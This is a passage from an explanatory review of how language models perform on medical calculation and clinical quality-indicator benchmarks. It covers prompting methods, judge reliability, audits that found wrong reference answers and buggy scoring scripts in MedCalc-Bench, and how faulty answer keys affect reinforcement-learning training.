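| Krohn-Grimberghe | No example | GLM-4.7, 275 questions | 36.0% |
| Krohn-Grimberghe | No example | GLM-4.6V, perhaps with code | 51.9% |
| Warner and colleagues | No calculator | Average of 61 models | 43.9% |
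| Zhong and colleagues | One example | Best result | 62.7% |

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the figures are a lower bound on what the best systems can now do with a plain prompt. The newer models also make it hard to say how much of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from better models and how much from corrected reference answers.

Krohn-Grimberghe found three common failures when the GLM models weren't given a rule. They made small errors with powers and logarithms that pushed the result outside the 5% margin. They took values from the wrong visit when a note described several. They also used a different version of a formula from the one in the reference solution, such as the 2009 CKD-EPI equation for kidney function instead of the 2021 version. A doctor might accept some of the answers with this last problem, because several versions are in medical use and the question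 doesn't always say which to use.

### CMQCIC-Bench and the facts-first method

Scores are much higher on the Chinese quality indicators. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B answered 95.5% of the 785 questions correctly. They put human performance at 95.0%, and the difference of about four questions is too small to show that the model is better than people. These scores can't be compared directly with those on MedCalc-Bench, because the questions have only two possible answers and the prompt always includes the indicator's rule.

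The best scores came from a method that Yu and colleagues call Clinical Fact-based Inferential Rule reasoning (CF-IR), which separates reading the note from reasoning about it. The prompt contains the note, the fill-in-the-blank facts and the logical rules that experts had checked. The model first fills in every blank and cites the passage in the note that supports it, or writes "Not sure" if there is none. It then applies the rules to the completed list.

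In the previous section, one patient's artery stayed open but blood flow only reached TIMI grade 2. One model stated that no significant narrowing remained after the stent and answered "Yes". It read the note correctly but left out the condition about blood flow. The method makes that condition harder to skip by including a blank for the TIMI grade and a rule that requires a 3.

Yu and colleagues report that the method improved on chain-of-thought prompting by 0.43% without an example and by 1.45% with one. These are relative gains. The average over 20 models rose by 0.30 points without an example, from 69.41 to 69.71, and by 1.11 points with one, from 76.62 to 77.73. Adding an example raised the average far more, by 7 to 8 points with either method.

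The small average hides large effects in both directions:

| Model | Rule and note only | Chain of thought | Facts first | Chain of thought and one example | Facts first and one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.8 | 87.5 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5 | 63.1 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 85.9 |
| Apollo-72B (medical) | 68.9 | 76.2 | 72.6 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
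| HuatuoGPT2-14B (medical) | 53.6 | 55.3 | 46.4 | 52.1 | 43.3 |
| Average of 20 models | 63.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 77.7 |

Without an example, the method helped eight of the nine general models with 7 billion parameters or more. It hurt most of the smaller ones and most of the medical ones, which may have struggled with the longer instructions.

It is also unclear whether the order of the steps explains the improvement. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the indicator's original rule, while the facts-first prompt contained a version that GPT-4o had rewritten and experts had corrected. Yu and colleagues also tried a variant in which the model had to break up the original rule itself before looking for facts. This variant averaged 71.3%, below the 76.6% for chain of thought with an example. Rewriting and correcting the rule may therefore matter more than the order of the steps.

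Some scores in the table are below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. The prompts also allowed the reply "Not sure", which never earned a point.

The best medical model, Apollo-72B, was 9 points behind the best general one. Apollo's developers started from an earlier generation of Qwen, which weakens this gap as evidence against medical training. Newer medical models compare better with the general models they are built on. Warner and colleagues found that Google's MedGemma 27B beat other models in 50% of comparisons across 19 medical tests, while Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is built on, did so in 46%.

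### Checking the formula, the values and the arithmetic

Step-level grading marks the choice of rule, the extracted facts and the calculation separately. Wang and colleagues applied it to MedCalc-Bench after removing 108 faulty questions, which left 940. A second language model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, acted as judge and gave four marks to each response:

1. Does the formula or scoring table match the one in a reference library?
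2. Do all the extracted values match the annotated ones?
3. Is each arithmetic step valid, whatever the formula and values?
4. Does the final answer match the reference answer?

A response passed only if all four marks were positive. Under this scheme, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

One of the cases concerns a 57-year-old man with a diabetic foot, a blood sodium of 127 mmol/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. Very high glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so doctors calculate what the sodium would be without this effect. The question asked for the Hillier equation:

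corrected sodium = 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2.

The model instead calculated

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4.

The model used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100. The two mistakes partly cancel out, so the result is 1.8 below the correct one. MedCalc-Bench accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so the original grading counts the answer as correct.

The margin is so wide here because it applies to the whole sodium value, most of which the model can copy from the note. The model only has to calculate the correction, which should be 10.2, and its answer of 8.4 is 18% too small. With the rest of the formula right, any coefficient from 0.008 to 0.040 would have passed.

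Wang and colleagues also replaced the 5% margin, so the 19-point fall does not measure hidden mistakes alone. An answer with two decimal places now had to be within 0.005 of the reference. Some responses with the right formula and values may therefore have failed for imprecise arithmetic. It is uncertain how strictly the judge applied this rule, since its printed instructions told it to accept answers rounded to the nearest whole number.

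Many correct totals seem to have faulty reasoning behind them. When Wang and colleagues prompted models for only an answer, they could grade only that answer, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 29% of the additive scores right. With chain-of-thought prompting, every step had to be right for a total to count, and the same model got 17%. Qwen3-14B fell from 40% to 27%. Writing out the reasoning usually helps on these tasks, so the stricter grading is the more likely cause of the drop.

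Small models have still improved a lot. With one worked example, Qwen3-14B passed all four checks on about 65% of the 940 questions, while GPT-4o passed them on 57% with the same prompt. In 2024, GPT-4 scored only 51% under the more lenient grading, though more of the reference answers were wrong in that version of the questions.

Wang and colleagues also counted types of mistakes, and one response could contain several. For Llama 3.1 8B without an example, the judge found a wrong or invented formula in 757 responses and arithmetic errors in 426. It found a missing value in 308, a misjudged clinical meaning (such as treating a trace of fluid in the abdomen as none) in 305 and a wrong value from the note in 301. One worked example cut formula errors to 295 and wrong values to 194, but arithmetic errors rose slightly, to 455. A weak model that has to rely on memory thus fails mostly on the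 formula, and once an example shows the formula, most of the remaining errors are in arithmetic and reading.

### How far to trust the judge

Step-level grading depends on a judge that can itself be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with two medical experts on 46 responses:

| Step | Two experts agree | Judge and experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Extracted values | 84.8% | 78.3% |
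| Calculation | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Final answer | 95.7% | 97.8% |

Agreement between the judge and the experts was high for the final answer, which is easy to check, and lowest for the extracted values, where they disagreed on more than one response in five. This makes conclusions about reading, the step that depends most on the note, less reliable. The experts also disagreed with each other about values in 15% of cases, so part of the problem is that it isn't always clear what counts as a correct reading.

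The step blamed for a model's failure can depend on which judge grades the response. In one experiment, a model had the formula but did the arithmetic in words, and three judges were used to identify responses in which the calculation was the first step to fail. These made up 32% of all failures according to the DeepSeek judge, 17% according to GPT-4o-mini and 7% according to GPT-4.1. A claim that models fail "mainly at arithmetic" could therefore reflect little more than the researcher's choice of judge.

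### Facts and logic in the Chinese indicators

Yu and colleagues also used a DeepSeek model as judge to grade the facts behind the answers on CMQCIC-Bench. Across six models and four prompts, 86% of the answers were correct, but only 72% of the facts were. Even the best combination, Qwen2.5-72B with the facts-first method and an example, got fewer facts right (90%) than answers (96%).

Some of the facts that the judge marked as wrong were probably left out rather than misread. With chain-of-thought prompting and an example, Qwen2.5-72B had 69% of the facts right, and the facts-first method raised this to 90%. The share of correct answers rose much less, from 91% to 96%. A model that writes freely can stop once it has enough facts to answer. If the GCS has improved, for example, the haemorrhage indicator is true and the model need not mention the NIHSS. The judge still checks for every fact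 on its list. The facts-first prompt makes the model write them all down.

Yu and colleagues suspect that their scoring of facts was too strict. When they asked models about each fact separately, Llama 3.1 70B got only 40% right, though it answered 85% of the full questions correctly. A model can get a True-or-False question right without knowing the facts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

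The judge then looked for the earliest mistake in each wrong answer. With chain-of-thought prompting and no example, the first mistake was factual in 19% of all answers and logical in 11%. With the facts-first method, these figures were 23% and 7%. When the prompt included an example, the first mistake was factual in 17% of answers under either method, and logical in 7% with chain-of-thought prompting and 5% with the facts-first method. Factual errors were therefore more common throughout, and the facts-first method reduced only logical errors. Yu and colleagues checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 87% of them.

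One of the fact errors came from a question on whether a hospital had screened a patient with Parkinson's disease for depression and anxiety. The note recorded that the patient's HAMD score had dropped from 23 to 2 and the BDI score from 14 to 4. The model replied that the record did not clearly mention any screening. HAMD and BDI are questionnaires for depression, so the note contained the evidence, but the model failed to connect those names with the question, and a search for the word "depression" would have missed them too.

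The percentages separate fact errors from logic errors too sharply. Counting only the earliest mistake hides any faulty logic that follows a wrong fact. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues gave models the verified facts and the rules without the note. Qwen2.5-72B still got 6% of the answers wrong, although the judge had classed only about 1% of its answers as logic errors in the ordinary facts-first test. Perhaps a bare list of facts leaves out context that helps a model interpret the rule.

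### When the question does not name the rule

In the two benchmarks above, the question specifies what to calculate or which indicator to check, whereas a hospital laboratory report comes with no such instruction. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench, which includes 365 Chinese laboratory reports with little other information about the patient. The model has to recognise the medical problem, decide what to calculate and recommend what should happen next.

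One case involves a patient with fatty liver disease. A good response calculates the FIB-4 index, which estimates liver scarring from age, two liver enzymes and the platelet count, and uses it to judge the patient's risk. All the values are available, but nobody has asked for the index.

Physicians broke each expected response into small criteria with different weights, 2,992 in all. An automated grader checked whether responses from ten models met them. The average scores, out of 1, were:

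| Stage | Average of ten models | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying clinical information | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
| Calculation | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Matching evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Applying evidence | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommendation | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

The ten models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so old technology does not explain the low scores. Gaps in guideline knowledge do not explain them either, because the same models each answered between 311 and 318 of 319 multiple-choice questions on guidelines correctly.

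The 0.392 for calculation reflects whether a model attempts the calculation as well as whether it gets the arithmetic right. A model that doesn't attempt the FIB-4 index gets no points for it, just like one that gets the sum wrong. Since these models can surely multiply and divide four numbers, many of the lost points probably come from calculations they never attempted.

The score for matching evidence needs similar care. To meet these criteria, a response had to state the applicable rule and name a source for it, so a doctor who applied the right threshold without mentioning the guideline would fail too. All ten models scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which suggests that a low matching score does not mean the model lacked the rule. However, the score of 0.165 does mean that a reader could seldom trace the advice to its source.

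Long responses also have more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for concise, normal and detailed responses, and the scores rose with length. Some of the reasoning that seems missing was therefore just left out of a short response. The grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments and did best on calculation. The physicians often disagreed among themselves about whether a response had applied the evidence correctly, so the 0.366 is less certain.

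The two medical systems in the test, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, ranked first and second on the laboratory reports. OpenEvidence had the best scores for calculation and for applying evidence. Zhao and colleagues used it through its website, under different conditions from the other models, and they warn against generalizing from two examples to medical systems as a whole.

### How reading errors add up

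The previous section estimated how often a model gets every fact right if its mistakes are independent. For k facts, each read correctly with probability p, the formula is

p × p × ... × p = pᵏ.

With six facts and p = 97%, the probability of reading all six correctly is 0.97⁶ = 0.83, so the model gets at least one fact wrong in 17% of six-fact questions. To get all six right 95% of the time, it would need to read each fact with 99.1% accuracy.

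This effect could explain much of the difference between types of questions in MedCalc-Bench. With a worked example, GPT-4 got 77.5% of the physical measurements right and 33.8% of the risk scores. Physical measurements need 2 facts on average, and an accuracy of 88% per fact would give 0.88² = 77%. Risk scores need 11.5, and 91% per fact would give 0.91^11.5 = 34%. By this rough calculation, GPT-4 handled each fact about as well in risk scores as in measurements, and got fewer risk scores right because they need more facts. The per-fact accuracies also reflect mistakes in the formula and the arithmetic.

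Questions about dates do not fit the pattern. They need only 2 facts from notes of about 25 words, yet GPT-4 got fewer than half of them right. The notes contained almost nothing to misread, so it must have failed mostly on the rule or on counting days.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often wrong. Suppose a model picks the wrong hospital visit in 3% of notes and takes all six values from it, but makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy per fact is still 97%, and it gets all six values right in 97% of notes. At the other extreme, if no note contains more than one mistake, the mistakes are spread over 6 × 3% = 18% of notes, and only 82% have all six values right. At 97% accuracy per fact, the share of fully correct notes can therefore be anywhere from 82% to 97%, and assuming independence gives 83%, near the bottom of that range.

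Real mistakes can cluster for several reasons. A model that confuses two visits or misses a change of units gets several values wrong at once, and a long or badly written note makes every fact harder to find. Facts can also depend on each other. If a model overlooks that a patient has a breathing tube, it may misjudge both the verbal component of the GCS and the reason for a low score.

Wrong facts can also be harmless when the answer is a number. In the HEART score, reading an age of 52 as 58 changes nothing, because both get 1 point. In the sodium example, misreading the glucose as 257 instead of 527 would give 130.8, just inside the accepted range, but misreading the sodium as 172 instead of 127 would put the answer far outside it. Errors on yes-or-no items in an additive score are the most likely to change the answer, because one wrong item always changes the total unless another mistake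 cancels it.

If a is the share of questions with all facts right, and u the chance that an answer survives when some fact is wrong, then

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × u,

provided that the model makes no other mistakes. With a = 83% and u = 50%, as for a True-or-False question that a wrong fact turns into a coin toss, accuracy would be 92%. A benchmark would then report an error rate of 8% for a model that misreads something in 17% of notes.

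The results from CMQCIC-Bench go well beyond this. Its questions need 3.6 facts on average, and 72% of facts were right. If mistakes were independent, only 0.72^3.6 = 31% of answers would have every fact right, and deciding the rest by coin toss would bring accuracy to 65%. Actual accuracy was 86%. Either mistakes must cluster in certain notes, or many wrong facts didn't change the answer, or the judge marked facts as wrong that the model merely left out. Probably all three play a part, but the published averages don't show how much each contributes. Reporting how many answers had every fact right would be more useful than reporting the average share of correct facts.

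### Short, selected and public notes

These tests measure accuracy per fact on notes that are easier to read than a hospital record. On average, a MedCalc-Bench note has about 530 words and a Med Evidence Bench prompt with a laboratory report has 666 tokens. The public notes in CMQCIC-Bench are shorter still. A patient who has spent three weeks in hospital has dozens of documents, with copied passages and contradictory values. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model can find the one relevant GCS score among forty in such a record.

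Because the researchers had already screened out unsuitable notes and patients, a high benchmark score cannot show that a model would notice when a patient's weight is missing or the patient is unsuitable. On a ward, someone would have to check for these problems before the model's accuracy on complete notes was of much use.

Many of the notes are public, as are the questions and reference answers. Developers train language models on internet text, which may include some of these cases, perhaps with their solutions. None of these studies shows that such exposure raised the scores, but a public benchmark can't rule it out. Yu and colleagues' private set of hospital notes could have provided a check, but they used it only to study small models, so there is no score on private notes to compare with the 95.5%.

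Finally, the averages do not reflect the mix of calculators that any particular hospital uses. MedCalc-Bench gives its calculators roughly equal weight, however often doctors use them. GPT-4's accuracy with an example ranged from 28% for severity scores to 78% for physical measurements. A stroke unit that only needed the GCS and the NIHSS would learn little from the overall accuracy of 51%, and would have to test a model on those two scales with its own notes.

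## Audits of the benchmarks' answer keys

Every score in the previous section depends on the reference answers being right, and two audits found that many of MedCalc-Bench's are wrong. In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked all 1,047 answers in the original test set. They updated their figures in April 2026. Krohn-Grimberghe examined the scripts that calculated the answers. Both audits went further than Wang and colleagues, who had a board-certified clinician re-examine the questionable items before removing 108 of them.

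### Three rounds of checking

Ye and colleagues first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, each note and question with the reference answer and the facts behind it. They let the model search the web and instructed it to flag only clinically important mistakes. They ran it five times on every answer and counted an answer as a likely error only if at least four runs rejected it. This identified 279 likely errors across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician then chose seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with the model's criticism of all seven.

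In the second round, Gemini got only the note and the question, because seeing an answer can influence whoever checks it. It could search the web and run code, and it had to either work out an answer or reply that the note did not allow one. The researchers accepted a new answer if at least four of five runs agreed on it, which gave them new answers to 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the old answer by more than 5%, and for another 66 questions the new answer was that the note did not allow one. So at least 286 questions, or 27% of the test set, probably had a reference answer that was wrong or could not be computed from the note.

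The 27% is a minimum in one sense, because it counts the old answers to the 160 questions on which the runs disagreed as correct. If those answers were wrong as often as the rest, the share would be 32%. But a disagreement between two answers does not show which one is wrong, so the third round was meant to determine that.

Three physicians, from pediatrics, anesthesiology and oncology, answered 50 of the 286 disputed questions. Each question went to one physician, who answered it by hand without seeing the old or new answer and could also reply that it could not be answered from the note. The physicians agreed with 37 of the new answers (74%) and 10 of the old ones (20%).

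The 20% applies only to the 50 questions the physicians reviewed. All 50 were disputed, and the researchers drew them from a list that put the largest disagreements first. The physicians reviewed none of the 761 undisputed questions. If the old answer is right in a fifth of all disputed cases, about 229 old answers are wrong, or 22% of the test set, plus any errors among the undisputed questions.

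The physicians decided that 16 of the 50 cases had no possible answer. The old key gives a number for every question, so it could not be right on those. For the other 34, the old answer differed from the physician's by an average of 73% of the midpoint of the two numbers, roughly the difference when one number is twice the other. The new answers differed by 20%.

The test of agreement was also lenient. For whole-number scores below 20, a difference of one point still counted as agreement, whereas MedCalc-Bench requires an exact match.

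### Misread facts

One question asks for a man's albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure that helps doctors detect a build-up of acids in the blood. The formula adjusts for albumin, a blood protein:

corrected gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin).

The patient is a 58-year-old with diabetes and dangerously acidic blood. His sodium is 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5, so the gap before the adjustment is 30, far above normal. The note does not give his albumin. GPT-4 supplied a value of 17.1 g/dL, which is his haemoglobin and is physiologically impossible for albumin. The script then calculated

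30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75,

and that became the reference answer. A model that assumed a normal albumin and answered 30 would get no credit, and neither would one that pointed out the missing value.

Medical professionals had checked the facts in the test set, so they missed this error too. Khandekar and colleagues do not report how often these reviewers disagreed with GPT-4. Medical professionals did not check the much larger set of training questions, which developers can use to improve their models.

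### Errors in the rule code

An error in a script can make the answer wrong for every patient it applies to, while a misread fact affects only one answer. Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 scripts with the original publications, MDCalc or clinical guidelines, wrote tests for each, and found over 20 errors. This count can't be compared with the 27% because it covers faults in the code, some of which, such as a broken file path, may not have changed any reference answer.

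In the simplest example, Ye and colleagues found a GCS calculation in which the script added one component's points twice. The patient in the first section, with E2 V2 M4, has a total of 8. Counting the motor response twice would give 12 and change the classification of the head injury from severe to moderate. With any component doubled, a fully alert patient would score at least 19, although the maximum is 15. Krohn-Grimberghe also corrected how the GCS script handles a component that can't be tested, such as speech in a patient with a breathing tube.

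Another error came from a missing letter. The Charlson Comorbidity Index estimates a patient's long-term survival from age and existing diseases, with 1 point for mild liver disease and 3 for moderate or severe disease. The script looked for this information in a field misspelled as "liver_diease", found no value, and gave no points, just as it would for a patient with a healthy liver. A 55-year-old with severe liver disease and no other illness would get 1 point, for age, instead of 4. The script for APACHE II, a severity score used in intensive care, similarly left out the points for chronic illness because it used two different names for the same field.

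The third error is a wrong coefficient in the 2021 CKD-EPI equation for kidney function. For a man with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the equation is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age.

The script divided creatinine by 0.7, the value for women. For the 78-year-old man in the rivaroxaban example, whose creatinine is 1.2, the correct result is 62, but the script gives 46. Its result would be 26% too low for every man with a creatinine above 0.9. That is far outside the 5% margin, so the grader would reject a correct answer.

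An even larger error affected fentanyl patches, which deliver a strong opioid through the skin. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose into the equivalent amount of morphine. The script multiplied the patch's dose by 0.13, where the current US guideline uses 2.4. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour should count as 60 mg of morphine a day, but the script would count it as about 3 mg.

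Not all of the corrections fix a clear mistake. One updates MELD-Na, a score for severe liver disease, to MELD 3.0. Another seems to introduce an error. CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, gives a point for a urea above 7 mmol/L, equivalent to a blood urea nitrogen of about 19.6 mg/dL. Krohn-Grimberghe changed the threshold in the script from above 19 to above 20. A patient with exactly 20 mg/dL has a urea of 7.1 mmol/L and should get the point, but the revised code doesn't give it.

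### Questions with no single answer

Better reading and better code do not help when a question has more than one correct answer, often because it does not state a time point. The admission scores have the same problem. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 at an outpatient visit on 28 July 2016 and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. With his weight of 49 kg, Cockcroft-Gault gives 61 mL/min for the first date and 30 for the second. Both results are correct for their dates, and the difference could change a drug dose.

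The two audits would classify this case differently. Krohn-Grimberghe accepts only the second result and counts the first as a model error, under the rule that values should come from the first emergency visit or hospital admission. Even the accepted calculation uses the man's weight from the July visit. Ye and colleagues would fault the question, because MedCalc-Bench questions rarely specify the point in time to be scored. This was one of two recurring reasons their physicians gave for calling an answer debatable.

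The other was that rules change over time and from place to place. Before 2023, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) multiplied a daily methadone dose above 60 mg by 12 to get the morphine equivalent. The current guideline multiplies by 4.7. For 80 mg of methadone, the results are 960 mg and 376 mg. Ye and colleagues found documents from Maryland and Utah that still reflected the older multipliers in 2025, so a doctor there could defend either number.

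Missing facts make up a further group, which includes the man without an albumin result. A related problem is a patient whom the formula does not fit. One question asks for a woman's sodium corrected for high blood sugar, using the Hillier equation from the previous section. Her glucose was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The script applied the equation anyway:

141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.4.

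The note contains every number the equation needs, so a check for missing values would not have caught the problem. Ye and colleagues recommend keeping such questions in the benchmark with "cannot be computed" as the reference answer, which would give a model credit for abstaining.

### The effect on measured accuracy

Wrong reference answers make models look less accurate than they are, and a rough calculation shows how large the loss can be. If a share w of the reference answers is wrong, and a model with true accuracy a never happens to match a wrong one, then

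measured accuracy = a × (1 − w).

A model with true accuracy a loses a × w, where w is the share of the key's answers that are wrong. If all the disputed answers are wrong, w is 27%, so a model with a true accuracy of 60% loses 16 points and one with 85% loses 23. Better models lose more, so the faulty key also brings models' scores closer together. These two differ by 25 points in true accuracy, but the benchmark would show a difference of 18.

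By the same calculation, a perfect model would score 73%. In Krohn-Grimberghe's survey, the highest published score on the original questions is 74%, from a system trained on the benchmark's training questions. Either some of the disputed answers are right, or the system learned to reproduce some of the mistakes in the key.

### Faulty answers as training rewards

Developers also use reference answers to train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program compares the result with the reference answer and gives a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. A wrong reference answer can therefore teach the model to make the same mistake, as well as distort a score.

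To measure this effect, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, in the same order and with the same settings. The only difference was that one copy's rewards were based on the original answers and the other's on new answers, which Gemini had produced in the same way as for the test set. The models had no calculator, and their prompt allowed them to answer "unknown".

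For each question, the model wrote eight answers. An answer earned 0.1 for being in a readable format and 0.9 for matching the reference answer within 5%. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compared each answer's reward with the average of the eight, and made answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose a patient's GCS is 8 but the reference answer is 12. If six of the model's eight answers are 8 and two are 12, the correct ones earn 0.1 each and the wrong ones earn 1.0. The correct answers score below the average of 0.325, so training pushes the model away from them. If all eight answers are 8, each earns the average score of 0.1, and the question has almost no effect on training.

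Ye and colleagues tested both models on the 887 questions with new reference answers. The model trained on the new answers got 71.4% right and the one trained on the original answers got 62.6%, a difference of 8.7 points when calculated from the unrounded scores. Training on the new answers gave the higher score in all nine combinations of training settings they tried.

The gap is much smaller than the 27% of answers in dispute, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the training is somewhat resilient to errors in the key. The GCS example suggests a reason. A model will hardly ever produce an anion gap of −2.75 by itself, so it rarely earns a reward for matching that reference answer and learns little from it. A consistent error, such as giving no points for liver disease, is easier to learn because the model can produce it by chance and then be rewarded for it repeatedly.

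Some of the 8.7 points may also come from learning when to abstain. The new answer is "cannot be computed" for 7.4% of the 887 test questions. The original key always has an answer, so the model trained on it never earned the main reward for writing "unknown". If the model stopped writing it, it would lose up to 7.4 points on those questions. Failing to reward abstention is a fault in the original key, but a different one from training the model on wrong medical answers.

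Gemini was also the source of both the test answers and the rewards for the model trained on the new answers, which favours that model if Gemini has systematic biases. Ye and colleagues therefore compared the two models on the 50 questions that physicians had also answered, but 50 questions are too few to measure a gap of this size precisely. On three other test sets, MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, the model trained on the new answers was ahead by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. Training on the faulty key did make the other model worse, but the harm was small on questions outside the original benchmark.

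### Can a model check the key?

An obvious objection to both audits is that they relied heavily on language models. The key needed checking because of GPT-4's mistakes, and Gemini can misread a note too. Running Gemini five times removes random errors, but if it misunderstands a rule the same way every time, all five runs will give the same wrong answer. A key written by Gemini could also favour models that interpret notes as Gemini does.

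Physicians reviewed the disputed questions without knowing either key's answers, and they agreed with the new key almost four times as often as with the old one. A preference for Gemini's style can't explain that result.

In the review, the new answers did not match the physician's in 13 of the 50 cases. At that rate, about 74 of the 286 replacements would be wrong, or 7% of the test set. With only one physician per question, it is unclear how many of the mismatches are Gemini's mistakes and how many are questions on which two doctors would differ. The review also can't reveal errors that GPT-4 and Gemini share, because physicians saw only questions on which the two keys disagreed. Ye and colleagues do not present their answers as definitive, and they argue that such benchmarks need regular audits, numbered versions and continuing oversight by clinicians.

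Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone over four weekends, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to help review the code and medical sources, and reports no blind review by physicians. These limitations matter more when a correction depends on reading a guideline correctly, as with the CURB-65 threshold. Anyone can check most of the other findings in the script, such as the missing letter in "disease".

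### MedCalc-Bench Verified

The benchmark's developers have also been revising it, releasing versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and MedCalc-Bench Verified that December. They describe MedCalc-Bench Verified as the replacement for version 1.2. According to the release notes, they repaired calculators and provided new notes for some patients who did not fit the question. Ye and colleagues criticise the release notes for not explaining how the developers verified the answers or decided which questions to leave out.

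The revision replaced questions as well as correcting answers. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test questions and their annotations, and the changes in Verified are similarly extensive. The test set also grew from 1,047 to 1,100 questions. Scores on the old and new versions therefore come largely from different questions.

Ye and colleagues showed how much the version matters with two Claude models from 2025. Anthropic had published MedCalc-Bench scores for them in January 2026 without saying which version it used. The researchers ran both models on the original and on version 1.2, with the same prompt and with Python for the arithmetic:

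| Model | Anthropic's figure | Original version | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

The same models scored 15 and 18 points higher on the newer version. Corrected answers probably explain part of the rise, but the new questions may also be easier. Anthropic's figures are closer to the results on the original version, so Ye and colleagues infer that the company used it. Anyone who compared Anthropic's 54.4% with another company's score on version 1.2 could mistake a difference between test sets for a difference between models.

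Verified still contains errors. Krohn-Grimberghe used it to test GLM-4.6V with the text of each rule in the prompt, then tried the stronger GPT-5.2 on the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of the remaining 58 failures, or half, to the model and 19 to faulty reference answers or grading, and found the other 10 too ambiguous to decide. The mismatched field names in APACHE II caused 10 of the 19, and conflicting units between the note and the reference answer caused 4. Verified could contain more faults, because this check covered only questions that both models had failed.

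## Experiments that supply the rule, a calculator or extra training

Krohn-Grimberghe's audit of MedCalc-Bench was part of an experiment on how much better a model does when it is given the rule instead of having to remember it. Doctors who need an APACHE II score look up the scoring table, so a test that makes a model recall it may measure the wrong skill. Other researchers have given models a calculator, a set of rules to choose from, or extra training. When the questions stay the same, a rise in the score helps to show which failure the change fixed.

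### Open-book prompting

Open-book prompting means giving the model the text of the rule together with the note. Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula or scoring table to the standard prompt, with a definition and unit for each value. Another version also told the model to list the patient's visits in order, pick the first emergency visit or admission, and take its values from there. The results on MedCalc-Bench Verified were:

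| Model | Questions | Standard prompt | With the rule | With the rule and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the rule. The extra instructions led to the accepted answer for the man in the previous section who had two creatinine values, but with them GLM-4.6V got only six more questions right overall, and GLM-4.7 got four fewer.

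The 51.9% starting score may already reflect the use of a calculator, because GLM-4.6V may have used Python for the arithmetic even under the standard prompt. If so, its 30-point rise shows the effect of the rule on a model that already had a calculator. GLM-4.7 rose by almost 50 points, but it could also run Python and may have started doing so only when it had a formula. Without a count of how often each model ran code, the gains can't be cleanly divided between the rule and the calculator.

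The rule text also came from the benchmark's own files, so it showed which version of a formula the answer key used. That would help even a model that already knew both the 2009 and the 2021 CKD-EPI equations.

### The estimate of 94.7 to 97.4%

To estimate how far a stronger model could get, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the rule, web search and other tools, but only for the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. Adding these to the 902 that GLM-4.6V had solved gives

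(902 + 140) ÷ 1,100 = 94.7%.

This assumes that GPT-5.2 would also solve all 902, which nobody tested. That is reasonable for most of them, but GLM-4.6V may have reached some correct answers by luck, and a stronger model can interpret an ambiguous note in a way that doesn't match the answer key. If GPT-5.2 failed 3% of the 902, the total would drop to 92.3%. The higher figure of 97.4% also counts 29 failures as correct, 19 of them blamed on the answer key or the grading and 10 too ambiguous to judge.

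### Does the benchmark mostly test memory and arithmetic?

Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that it does, and attributes about 30 percentage points of lost accuracy to forgotten formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and only 3 to 5 to reading the note. The open-book experiment directly supports the figure for formulas. The evidence for the arithmetic figure is much weaker, because it comes from the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2, which probably also reads notes better and could search the web.

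In the printed example of an arithmetic mistake, GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938^53, the age term in the CKD-EPI equation for a 53-year-old, as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. The error is 0.7%, so the final answer would fall outside the 5% margin only if the model also made larger mistakes.

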